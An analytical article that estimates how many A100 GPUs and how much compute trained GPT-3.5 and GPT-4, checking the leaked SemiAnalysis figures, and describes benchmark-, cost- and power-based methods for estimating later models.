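None of the figures from early 2023 is a sound count of the GPUs that trained GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Calculating one requires the hardware formula, whose inputs are the total compute, the type of chip, the utilization and the length of the run. OpenAI has disclosed none of these, but its public statements narrow down the chip and the dates, and Epoch AI has published an estimate of the compute.

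### When OpenAI trained it, and on what machine

The GPT-3.5 series began with a base model, code-davinci-002, and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, text-davinci-002. Both apparently came out in mid-March 2022. An improved version, text-davinci-003, followed on 28 November, and ChatGPT two days later. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, these models all share the same base model, so the estimate only has to cover one large pretraining run.

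The training data helps date that run. According to AIwire, OpenAI described the series as trained on text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021, so the newest documents date from September. OpenAI said the model finished training in early 2022. If the company had all its data before it started, the run fell within the roughly five and a half months between October 2021 and mid-March 2022. OpenAI also had to prepare the data and fine-tune the first released versions in that time. It could have started earlier and added newer documents during the run, but a run of one to three months fits the dates comfortably.

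The best evidence about the machine comes from *GPT-4*, OpenAI's March 2023 post announcing that model. OpenAI wrote that over the previous two years it had rebuilt its training software and designed a new supercomputer with Azure, and that a year earlier it had trained GPT-3.5 as "a first 'test run' of the system". "The system" could mean the software, the supercomputer or both, but the natural reading is that GPT-3.5 was trained on the new supercomputer rather than the 10,000-V100 machine Microsoft announced in 2020.

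That makes the A100 the likely chip. Nvidia announced the H100 only in March 2022, too late for this run, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's newer machine for OpenAI consisted of A100s. Speed alone doesn't rule out the older machine, since at the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-3, 10,000 V100s would take about four months to do 2.6e24 FLOP, roughly Epoch AI's figure for GPT-3.5.

The new supercomputer, later used for GPT-4, may not have been complete when GPT-3.5 was trained. Microsoft's Kevin Scott said it was delivered in 2022. If GPT-3.5 trained on it, the run either used a part that was ready early or lasted no more than the first two or three months of that year. Either way, the size of the finished machine is a poor guide to how many GPUs the run used.

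GPT-3.5 was a test run, which also suggests modest utilization. OpenAI said it "found and fixed some bugs" afterwards, and that the GPT-4 run was unprecedentedly stable by its own standards. Bugs can slow the chips down or force a team to repeat work, as happened with Beam. The calculations below use Epoch AI's typical utilization range of 30 to 50%, but the lower end is the better guess for GPT-3.5, and the true figure could be even lower.

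### How much computation the base model took

*Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, lists GPT-3.5's training compute as 2.578e24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's. The table shows the arithmetic for many other models, but for GPT-3.5 it only links to a separate notebook, so a reader of the table can't tell whether the estimate comes from hardware, from parameters and tokens, or from test scores. The table also lists the A100 as the training chip, which OpenAI has never confirmed.

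The estimate is far too uncertain to justify four digits. Epoch AI labels it "Speculative", which typically means that an estimate depends almost entirely on credible ranges for unreported facts such as the training time and hardware. The label corresponds to a 90% interval that extends by a factor of 31 in each direction. For GPT-3.5, the interval runs from 8e22 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's compute, to 8e25 FLOP, nearly four times the table's estimate for GPT-4. Neither end is believable for a model that OpenAI trained as a test run for GPT-4.

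In a memo about its model Inflection-1, OpenAI's rival Inflection AI sorted models by whether they had used more compute than PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google published in April 2022. It put GPT-3.5 in the group that had used no more than PaLM, and called this "a reasonable guess". Epoch AI's table lists PaLM at 2.53e24 FLOP, 2% below its figure for GPT-3.5, so the two companies' estimates are roughly compatible. But Inflection AI's guess sets only an upper limit, because a model with a third of PaLM's compute would have gone into the same group.

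The other company was xAI, which said that its model Grok-1 beat the other models in its compute class, including "ChatGPT-3.5". *Compute-intensive models* puts Grok-1 at 2.9e24 FLOP, close to its figure of 2.6e24 for GPT-3.5. The agreement is partly circular, because the GPT-3.5 figure is one of the inputs listed in the notes for Grok-1. Both companies also had a reason to put GPT-3.5 in their own class, since each wanted to show that its model did better than others trained with similar compute.

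The counting formula offers a different check, but it requires a parameter count, which OpenAI hasn't given. People usually assume 175 billion, the same as GPT-3. The evidence for this is thin. OpenAI had used the name "davinci" for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and it charged the same price for text-davinci-003 as for its other Davinci models. The table's notes also mention a Microsoft paper that gave the same figure, but its authors reportedly withdrew it because they didn't know the number.

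If the model did have 175 billion parameters, 2.6e24 FLOP would correspond to:

*2.6e24 ÷ (6 × 175 billion) ≈ 2.5 trillion tokens*

That is 14 tokens per parameter, which was unusually high at the time. GPT-3 used 1.7 and PaLM used 1.4. At GPT-3's ratio, the same compute would have trained a model with about 500 billion parameters, which seems too large given the ChatGPT model's name and price. The estimate is therefore right only if OpenAI trained on about eight times as much text as it used for GPT-3 without making the model any larger.

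OpenAI could have trained on the roughly 2.5 trillion tokens that 2.6e24 FLOP implies. According to the table, Google had assembled a dataset of 2.49 trillion tokens for a 137-billion-parameter model by 2021, and OpenAI had also added a large amount of code to its data. Still, the comparison with GPT-3 and PaLM is a reason to suspect that 2.6e24 is too high rather than too low. A third of that total, about 8.7e23 FLOP, would mean about 830 billion tokens, close to PaLM's 780 billion. Three times the total would mean 7.4 trillion tokens, about twice as many as the table gives for Falcon-180B and Amazon Titan, models of similar size released in September 2023.

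### What turning it into a chatbot added

The first ChatGPT also needed fine-tuning, but this hardly changes the total. OpenAI said it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, with slight differences in how it collected the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports how much compute those methods used.

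After the model has learned from human-written answers, a separate reward model learns from the human rankings to predict which answers people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

OpenAI reported the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP. For the 175-billion-parameter model, training on the written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.13% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, and the reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%. The reward model adds an estimated 0.2%, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which brings the total to about 2%.

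Fine-tuning probably took a smaller share of the compute for GPT-3.5. The compute needed for fine-tuning depends on the size of the model and the amount of fine-tuning data, not on how long pretraining lasted. If GPT-3.5 was as large as GPT-3 but took eight times the compute to pretrain, repeating InstructGPT's procedure would add about 0.24% to that compute. OpenAI went through several rounds of fine-tuning for ChatGPT, but even ten times as much would add less than 3%.

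Fine-tuning's share of GPU time could be higher than its share of computation, because chips often run inefficiently while a model generates text. At 30% utilization, InstructGPT's fine-tuning would take about 780 A100-days, or 100 A100s for eight days. At a tenth of that speed it would take 7,800 A100-days, which is still small next to the 320,000 that pretraining would need at 2.6e24 FLOP and 30% utilization.

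Fine-tuning made a much bigger difference to users than to the amount of hardware needed. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* points out that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which had taken over 130 times as much compute to pretrain. On standard language-processing tests, InstructGPT showed little or no improvement. ChatGPT's sudden success is therefore very weak evidence of the size of the cluster that trained it.

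### From compute to a number of GPUs

The table below gives the number of A100s needed for Epoch AI's estimate, rounded to 2.6e24 FLOP, and for one third and three times that total. The calculations use the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s.

| Length of run | Utilization | 8.7e23 FLOP | 2.6e24 FLOP | 7.8e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30% | 3,600 | 10,700 | 32,200 |
| 30 days | 50% | 2,100 | 6,400 | 19,300 |
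| 60 days | 30% | 1,800 | 5,400 | 16,100 |
| 60 days | 50% | 1,100 | 3,200 | 9,600 |
| 90 days | 30% | 1,200 | 3,600 | 10,700 |
| 90 days | 50% | 700 | 2,100 | 6,400 |

The largest count is 45 times the smallest. Compute accounts for a factor of nine, the length of the run for three, and utilization for 1.7. Different combinations can also produce the same count. For example, 10,700 GPUs could have supplied Epoch AI's total in one month or three times that total in three months. So even if GPT-3.5 were confirmed to have trained on about 10,000 A100s, the compute would remain uncertain.

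Comparable runs help to choose between the rows. PaLM is the closest match, because it finished at about the same time and used almost the same compute as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-3.5. Google trained it on 6,144 of its own TPU v4 AI chips for 1,200 hours and on half as many for another 336 hours. That equals 57 days on all 6,144 chips, which had a combined peak speed equal to that of about 5,400 A100s.

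PaLM's figures also support the 30% rows. Its developers reported a utilization of 46.2%, but dividing the total compute by all the chip-hours in *Compute-intensive models* gives an average of about 30%. Interruptions and repeated work could explain the gap, as they did for Beam. The same calculation gives 27% for Amazon Titan, which took 48 days on 13,760 A100s. At Titan's average speed, 2.6e24 FLOP would take about 360,000 A100-days, or 6,000 A100s for two months.

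Much better performance is possible. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, reached about 57% of peak with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 A100s, and at that speed GPT-3.5 would have taken two weeks. But ByteDance published that result in 2024, and OpenAI was using a new system for the first time. Microsoft also recalled a strong push to train bigger models "for a longer period of time". It described jobs that span thousands of GPUs and last for weeks, which fits the middle rows best, although the description isn't specific to GPT-3.5.

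A reasonable range is 1,000 to 11,000 A100s, and the best single guess is about 5,000 for two months. The low end assumes a third of Epoch AI's compute estimate and an efficient 60-day run, and the high end assumes the full estimate and a 30-day run at 30% utilization. The range excludes the 7.8e24 column, where three of the six counts are above 11,000, because that much compute would have required an implausible amount of text or a much larger model. The popular figure of 10,000 is near the top of the range. With 20,000 or 30,000 A100s at 30% utilization, OpenAI would have finished 2.6e24 FLOP in 16 or 11 days, which is possible but much shorter than the comparable runs.

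Apart from the GPU count itself, the most useful number OpenAI could disclose is the total GPU-hours, which it has already published for gpt-oss-120b. The highest and lowest estimates of the GPU count would then differ by a factor of three, because the length of the run would still be unknown. If OpenAI instead disclosed the exact compute, they would differ by a factor of five, because the utilization would be unknown too.

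## What did the GPT-4 leak say, and does it hold together?

Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 has a publicly circulated figure for every term in the hardware formula. OpenAI supplied none of them, and the researchers who built the model did not disclose the number of GPUs when they spoke to Fortune (2023). The figures come from a paywalled SemiAnalysis article published in July 2023 and spread mainly through reposted summaries.

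### How 25,000 became GPT-4's number

The figure of 25,000 GPUs was public five months before the article. *Analysts positive on NVIDIA's ChatGPT, AI opportunity* (Boughedda, 2023) reports that Morgan Stanley analysts wrote on 10 February 2023 that "GPT 5 is currently being trained on 25k GPUs". They valued the hardware at about $225 million, or $9,000 per GPU. The claim was on Twitter three days later, according to the newsletter *The Memo* (2023). Wccftech quoted the same analysts when it applied the figure to the current ChatGPT model.

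The bank probably named the wrong model. GPT-4 had finished training the previous August but wasn't public yet. In *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Kundu reports that Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5. The analysts may have heard the size of OpenAI's A100 cluster from a supplier and guessed what it was for, or guessed both.

After OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March, people discussing it online applied the bank's count to the new model. Some credited the note to JP Morgan. One calculation from that month assumed 25,000 A100s running for 90 days at 50% utilization, which gives about 3e25 FLOP. The 90 days was a guess based on when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were known to have finished training. So the GPU count and approximate duration in the later leak were already public, and neither shows that SemiAnalysis had inside information.

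Patel and Wong (2023) wrote the article, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They said their information came "from many sources", but didn't name any. In the free part, they wrote that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, that each token used only some of them, and that OpenAI served the model on A100s. The training figures were behind the paywall, but summaries soon appeared on social media and forums.

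Within a month, people were repeating the figures without citing a source. The programmer geohot (2023) wrote in *A Really Big Computer* that GPT-4 had trained on 25,000 A100s in about 90 days. He put the total at 3e25 FLOP, which matches the online calculation from March and is 40% higher than SemiAnalysis's total.

### What the summaries claimed

| Item | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| GPUs | about 25,000 A100s |
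| Length of run | 90 to 100 days |
| Utilization | about 32 to 36% |
| Training compute | about 2.15e25 FLOP |
| Cost | about $63 million, at $1 per A100-hour |
| Parameters | about 1.8 trillion, of which about 280 billion active |
| Training tokens | about 13 trillion |

The parameter counts follow from the mixture-of-experts design described in the summaries. GPT-4 supposedly has 16 experts, which are alternative blocks of about 111 billion parameters each. All tokens also share about 55 billion attention parameters, bringing the total to 1.83 trillion. Each token passes through two experts and the shared part, so it uses 277 billion active parameters.

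The 13 trillion tokens include repeats, because OpenAI supposedly trained the model on the text data twice and the code four times. According to the summaries, OpenAI later used about 2 trillion more tokens to train the model to handle images.

The summaries mix reporting with opinion. They describe the mixture-of-experts design as confirmed but the 1.8 trillion parameters as a belief, and one widely copied version ends with its writer's theory that OpenAI had collected college textbooks by hand. But they clearly reported SemiAnalysis correctly on two points. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), another SemiAnalysis article published a year later, gave the same total and the same 90 to 100 days in its free section.

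### Checking the arithmetic

The hardware formula reproduces the leaked total. With the middle of each range, it gives:

*25,000 GPUs × 95 days × 312 TFLOP/s × 34% ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP*

This consistency is less impressive than it looks, because SemiAnalysis may have calculated the utilization from the other figures. At full peak speed, 25,000 A100s would do 6.1e25 FLOP in 90 days and 6.7e25 in 100 days. Dividing 2.15e25 by those totals gives 35% and 32%, almost exactly the leaked range. If someone at OpenAI had measured the utilization, its range would have no reason to match the one produced by an outsider's uncertainty about the number of days.

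The total may be a calculation too. The counting formula gives:

*6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.16e25 FLOP*

That is within 1% of the leaked total. Independent records of a real run rarely agree so closely. For Beam, the two methods still differed by almost 10% after correction for lost time.

The simplest explanation is that SemiAnalysis started with the number of GPUs, days, active parameters and tokens. It could have calculated total compute from the parameters and tokens, then divided by the GPU time to get the utilization. In that case the hardware formula would balance whatever the four figures were, so agreement within one leak is not independent confirmation. That would require figures from separate sources, such as a GPU count from Microsoft and a token count from someone at OpenAI.

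The four leaked figures imply a utilization of 32 to 35%, which is plausible. It is a little above the averages of about 30% for PaLM and 27% for Amazon Titan, and below the upper limit of about 60% that SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall*, published in January 2023, gave for training large language models on A100s. A utilization of 5% or 90% would have meant that at least one figure was wrong. The figures would also have been inconsistent if all 1.8 trillion parameters were active, because training on 13 trillion tokens would then have taken 1.4e26 FLOP, twice what 25,000 A100s could do in 100 days at full speed. But their consistency is only weak evidence that the leak is accurate, since anyone familiar with large training runs could invent four numbers that fit together.

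The summaries' description of how OpenAI divided up the work is more detailed and also plausible. OpenAI supposedly split each layer of the model across 8 GPUs and the sequence of layers into 15 parts, so 120 GPUs held one copy. At that rate, 25,000 GPUs would hold about 208 copies, each processing different data.

Patel and Nishball say the model's weights and optimizer state (extra numbers that training stores for each parameter) need up to 10.8 terabytes of memory. A group of 120 A100s with 80 gigabytes each has only 9.6 terabytes. The model would therefore fit only if the optimizer state were split across the copies of the model, and the summaries list a technique for doing this as likely. The design would work equally well on 20,000 GPUs, with 167 copies, so it doesn't help settle the GPU count.

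Other details fit less well:

- At $1 an hour, 25,000 GPUs would cost $54 million for 90 days and $60 million for 100. Reaching $63 million would take 105 days or 26,250 GPUs.
- The summaries say that generating one token takes about 560 TFLOP. Two operations for each of 280 billion parameters make 560 billion, so the figure is a thousand times too high. The writer probably confused tera (trillion) with giga (billion).
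- They call the utilization extremely low and partly blame an absurd number of failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies. OpenAI, however, said that the GPT-4 run was unprecedentedly stable.

The first two are small slips that either SemiAnalysis or the people summarising its article could have made. The disagreement about failures is more interesting because it is one of the few points OpenAI has commented on. The two accounts of failures could both be true if OpenAI meant that the model learned steadily while individual machines kept breaking down, or if its earlier runs had been even worse.

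### SemiAnalysis's second count

Patel and Nishball kept the leaked total and duration but wrote that OpenAI had used about 20,000 A100s instead of 25,000, without explaining the change. They also gave the cluster's peak speed as 6.28e18 FLOP per second, which corresponds to about 20,100 A100s, so the lower figure wasn't a typing error.

Utilization rises to between 40 and 44% if fewer GPUs do the same work in the same time. SemiAnalysis could hardly have accepted that if it had a measured figure of 32 to 36%, so the change is another sign that the original range was calculated.

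Both counts could be correct if OpenAI had a cluster of 25,000 A100s and used about 20,000 of them for GPT-4. But neither SemiAnalysis nor the summaries offered this explanation, and SemiAnalysis may instead have received better information.

### Nvidia's keynote

Jensen Huang used similar figures at Nvidia's developer conference in March 2024. In Rex 五四三's transcript, *黃仁勳講稿|2024 GTC*, Huang says OpenAI's latest model has approximately 1.8 trillion parameters. He says training it took 30, 40 or 50 billion quadrillion operations, which is 3e25 to 5e25 FLOP. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* reported only the 30 billion quadrillion figure.

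Later in the talk, Huang said that training a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters "apparently" took three to five months on 25,000 Amperes, the chip generation that includes the A100. Huang did not call the model GPT-4 in either passage. The name appears in AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024), while NVIDIA uses the label "GPT-MoE-1.8T" in its own performance comparisons.

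The keynote is weaker evidence for the leak than many people think. Huang may well have known how many chips OpenAI had, because Nvidia sold them. But "apparently" suggests that he was repeating something he had heard, and the figures of 1.8 trillion parameters and 25,000 GPUs had been public for eight months. He was also using the model to show how much better Nvidia's new Blackwell chips were, which required only a realistic example.

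However, Nvidia doesn't seem to have copied everything from the leak. Huang said that 8,000 Hopper GPUs could do the same training in 90 days, while the summaries had given 8,192 H100s for about 55 days, which is far less GPU time. Huang's total is also at least 40% higher than the leaked one, and he said it came from multiplying the parameters by "several trillion" tokens. If he used all 1.8 trillion parameters in the counting formula, 3e25 FLOP would mean only 2.8 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the leaked token count. The two totals may therefore be similar partly by chance.

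The table shows what utilization each public set of figures implies.

| Source | A100s | Length of run | Total FLOP | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of the SemiAnalysis article, July 2023 | 25,000 | 90–100 days | 2.15e25 | 32–35% |
| geohot, August 2023 | 25,000 | about 90 days | 3e25 | 49% |
| Huang, March 2024 | 25,000 | 3–5 months | 3e25 to 5e25 | 30–82% |
| Patel and Nishball, June 2024 | 20,000 | 90–100 days | 2.15e25 | 40–44% |

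All but the top of Huang's range is physically plausible. Reaching the top, 5e25 FLOP, in three months would take 82% utilization, well above the practical limit for A100s, so that total is believable only if the run lasted closer to five months.

### Altman on cost and Inflection AI on compute

Altman commented only on the cost. At an MIT event in April 2023, someone asked him whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, and he replied that it had cost more, Kundu reported.

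Altman's remark is compatible with the leak, even though the leak implies a cost of only $54 million to $60 million. He didn't explain what his figure covered, and the leak's price of $1 per GPU-hour was only an assumption. At $2 an hour, the same run would cost $108 million to $120 million. Even at $1 an hour, including experiments would bring the cost to between $119 million and $132 million, using Cottier and colleagues' median ratio of 2.2. But Altman's remark would also be compatible with half as many GPUs or twice as many.

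Inflection AI was more specific, saying that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI, which estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1e25 FLOP, calculated that this would be 8.4e24 FLOP. But Inflection AI had reported 1.0e25 FLOP for Inflection-2, an earlier and weaker model. Epoch AI assumed that the newer model used at least as much compute as the older one, and entered 1.0e25 FLOP for both.

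If that assumption and the 40% are both right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5e25 FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch AI's figure. The image-training stage described in the leak could account for the difference, since another 2 trillion tokens at 277 billion active parameters would add 3.3e24 FLOP and bring the total to about 2.5e25. This match is weak evidence, because Inflection AI had no official access to OpenAI's figures. Its 40% must depend on its own estimate of GPT-4's compute, which may have come from the leak. A newer model can also use less compute than an older one and still perform better.

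### Models with published compute

The total has some support that doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge of OpenAI. In June 2024, Patel and Nishball wrote that every model released so far was roughly at GPT-4's level, and that several had used as much compute or more. Two of their examples were Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Meta's Llama 3 405B. Nvidia and Meta published the parameter and token counts, from which Epoch AI calculated 1.8e25 FLOP for Nemotron and 3.8e25 FLOP for Llama.

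Neither model's training compute can be used to work out an exact figure for GPT-4, because both models came out more than a year later, when developers had better methods, and Patel and Nishball considered the models' architecture inferior to GPT-4's. But the comparison makes a tenfold error in the leaked total unlikely. If the true total were 2e24 FLOP, GPT-4 would have used less compute than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-3.5. If it were 2e26, OpenAI would have used at least five times as much compute as Meta did for a model of similar ability.

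### Epoch AI's entry for GPT-4

Researchers often cite Epoch AI's figure of 2.1e25 FLOP instead of the leak. But Epoch AI says it estimated GPT-4's hardware and training time from "secondhand reporting", so citing both SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI for GPT-4's compute is, in effect, citing the same evidence twice.

Epoch AI also describes the figure's reliability in two different ways. In its guide to estimation, it uses GPT-4 as the example of a "Speculative" estimate, the same label as GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, the 90% interval would run from 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. The low end is only about twice GPT-3's compute, while the high end would take about 400,000 A100s running for 100 days at 60% utilization.

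In its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI labels the same estimate "Low-precision". It uses a separate label in that list, "Speculative", for models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The label matters when comparing GPT-4 with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute estimate could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction, no one could say with confidence that GPT-4 exceeded the threshold. Yet Epoch AI treats GPT-4 as known to exceed it, and uses GPT-4's benchmark scores to help find other models that might.

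The hardware figures support the more confident view. If OpenAI used 25,000 A100s for 90 days, GPT-4 would fall below the threshold only at a utilization under 16%, or under 21% with 20,000 GPUs. Epoch AI evidently considers the estimate good enough for everyday use, since Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, used it as a unit for measuring data centres.

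### How far to trust the count, the duration and the total

The best available estimate is 20,000 to 25,000 A100s. The type of chip is more certain than the number, because OpenAI could hardly have built a large cluster of H100s before GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. Bloomberg's report of tens of thousands of A100s, as summarised by TechSpot, is consistent with this range.

The number comes from SemiAnalysis, from a bank that apparently named the wrong model, and from Huang, who may have been repeating one of the other two. A somewhat lower count is possible. At the 60% utilization limit, 13,300 A100s could do 2.15e25 FLOP in 100 days, while 10,000 would need 133 days.

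GPT-4's training run probably lasted three to five months. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 after GPT-3.5, as its description of GPT-3.5 as a test run implies, the run had to fit between early 2022 and August, which leaves about seven months at most. Only SemiAnalysis gives the figure of 90 to 100 days, and Huang's range allows for a run 50% longer. It is unclear whether the leaked duration includes the image training.

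The total was probably between 1.5e25 and 5e25 FLOP, based on 20,000 to 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 150 days at 30 to 50% utilization. Both comparable models with published figures fall within that range. "About 2e25" is a reasonable figure, but the third digit in 2.15e25 is not meaningful. If SemiAnalysis calculated the total from parameters and tokens, an error in the GPU count would change only the utilization estimate, as happened when the firm lowered its count by a fifth and kept the same total.

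## How are models estimated when no hardware figures have leaked?

Nobody has published a full set of leaked training figures for the OpenAI models that followed GPT-4. Outsiders base their estimates on the models' test scores, the money OpenAI spent, or the data centres it used. For GPT-4.5, the estimates based on test scores and on hardware differ by a factor of almost four.

### Reading compute from test scores

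Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Epoch AI relies on this when a developer has disclosed too little for a direct calculation. Its method, benchmark imputation, has four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores for the model in question and for other models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that relates the known models' scores to their compute.
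3. Find the point where the curve reaches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Repeat this for every available benchmark and take the median.

In its simplest form, the curve and its inverse are:

*score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))*

*x = m + (1/k) × ln(score ÷ (1 − score))*

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the point at which models score 50%, and k is the steepness of the curve. Nearly solved benchmarks are of little help because, in the inverse, a small change in a high score produces a large change in the compute estimate. Suppose that ten times as much compute raises the score from 50% to 88%, which makes k equal to 2. Two extra percentage points, which could be luck, then raise the compute estimate by 10% for a model that scored 50%, but by 84% for one that scored 95%. Taking the median across benchmarks limits the effect of any single one.

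The choice of known models also affects the estimate. Epoch AI used only those that got at least as much performance from their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family, because it wanted to estimate models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were probably more efficient than Llama 3.

Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute is known, estimating each model's compute from the others and comparing the result with the true figure. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2 was close, at 3.4e24 FLOP against a true 3.0e24, but the one for DeepSeek-V2 was far too high, at 4.6e24 against 1.0e24. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's compute at 3.8e25 FLOP, so an average error would mean a true figure of either 1.7e25 or 8.4e25.

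Five of the seven published test results were too high. The largest model in the test was Llama 3 405B, at 3.8e25 FLOP, so the test can't show how the method performs on anything larger. Hiding only that model gave an estimate of 2.6e25, and hiding all three sizes of Llama 3 gave 4.6e25, so the estimate depends considerably on which comparison models remain.

Imputation also becomes less accurate as developers learn to get better performance from the same amount of compute. A curve fitted to older models estimates how much compute those models would have needed to reach a given score, but a newer model may have reached it with much less. Epoch AI declined to impute a compute figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has since said that public estimates of its models' compute have typically been too high.

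Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 are harder to estimate. They work through a problem at length before they answer, so their scores depend on the computing they use during the test as well as during training. Epoch AI gives no figure for either model, saying only that both probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, since OpenAI likely built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough hardware for training at that scale.

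Imputation from a model's scores can also underestimate its training compute if the developer used that compute inefficiently.

Epoch AI infers some of the compute figures in its database from benchmark scores. It advises excluding these figures from any study of how benchmark performance depends on compute, because the results would reproduce the relationship assumed in the estimates. The database records the estimation method so that users can filter out such figures.

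### From dollars to GPU-hours

Dividing a training cost by the hourly rental price of a GPU gives GPU-hours, which the hardware formula converts to compute. At $2 an hour, $50 million buys 25 million H100-hours. At 35% utilization of the H100's 16-bit peak, that is 3.1e25 FLOP.

The training cost sometimes comes from an executive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train", and the company made a similar comment about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI used the comment about 3.7 to derive a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. That range also contains Epoch's imputed figure of 3.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This mildly supports the imputation, but the top of the range is nine times the bottom, so an inaccurate estimate could also fall within it.

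Epoch AI combined a known training cost for the French company Mistral's Mistral Large model with prices from the cloud provider Scaleway to estimate that training took 1.1e25 FLOP. The price is the weak point in such calculations. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), renting an H100 for a year cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. Large customers often pay less than the market price, and a reported "training cost" may also include failed runs or staff.

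Researchers can estimate the size of a company's GPU fleet from its total spending, but not the size of a single training run. Epoch AI starts with reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because spending grew throughout both years, it estimates the annual rate OpenAI had reached by each December, then divides that rate by the cost of renting one GPU for a year, which is $17,520 at $2 an hour. This gives the equivalent of 1.64 million H100s at the end of 2025.

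### From buildings to GPUs

Epoch AI's preferred estimate of the fleet, 1.74 million, comes from electrical power instead. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. The basic calculation is:

*number of GPUs = power available to computers ÷ power per GPU*

The power per GPU has to include its share of the server, the network and other computing equipment. Epoch AI uses about 1,450 watts for an H100 and 2,090 for a GB200, a Blackwell chip. A hundred megawatts would run about 69,000 H100s or 48,000 GB200s. The GB200s would be about 1.8 times as fast in total, because each has 2.53 times the peak speed of an H100. An outsider who knows the power but guesses the wrong generation of chip gets both the count and the compute wrong.

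Data centres also use electricity for cooling and other equipment, and it isn't always clear whether published figures include this. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover whole facilities, in which case the computers would get less power and the fleet would be smaller.

The power and spending methods agree to within 6% for the end of 2025, which is useful evidence about the fleet. For the end of 2024, the power method gives 384,000 H100 equivalents and the spending method gives 506,000, though the ranges overlap. Epoch AI trusts the power figure more because it comes directly from OpenAI and doesn't require a guess at how spending rose within the year.

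*Epoch AI's Epoch impact report 2025* describes a project that uses satellite images and permits to track construction, power use and computing capacity at individual sites. Images taken over several months can show when a building could first have housed a training run, but not what ran inside. Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, or around 70 in the time GPT-4 took. The calculation doesn't identify which models, if any, trained there.

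Some of the inputs to these methods are public, while others are leaks or depend on unnamed sources.

| Input | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | developers and public leaderboards | public |
| Construction progress and site capacity | satellite images and permits | public evidence, interpreted by outsiders |
| OpenAI's power capacity | OpenAI | official disclosure |
| Cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amodei | official, but vague |
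| OpenAI's 2024 spending | investor documents shown to journalists | leak |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's yearly cloud bills | press reports | unofficial |
| Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 | OpenAI memo to investors | leak of a rival's estimate |

Public records can reveal little about hardware. Nvidia's annual report to regulators says that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed to a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself that way, and Epoch AI thinks it is very likely the company Nvidia meant. But Nvidia didn't disclose the number of chips or the share of revenue involved.

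Leaks provide more numbers, but those numbers can conflict. The OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, while press reports put Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill at 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which come from Amazon and Google. OpenAI may also have misjudged its rival's capacity or had reasons to overstate it.

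### Two figures for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 without disclosing its hardware. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run using ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so Epoch AI saw a 10% chance that the true value was lower and a 10% chance that it was higher.

The cluster size comes from Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and from another organisation's estimate. Epoch AI thought the run had probably started in May 2024 and ended in September. OpenAI later said that GPT-6 Astra was its first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, which is consistent with the top of the range.

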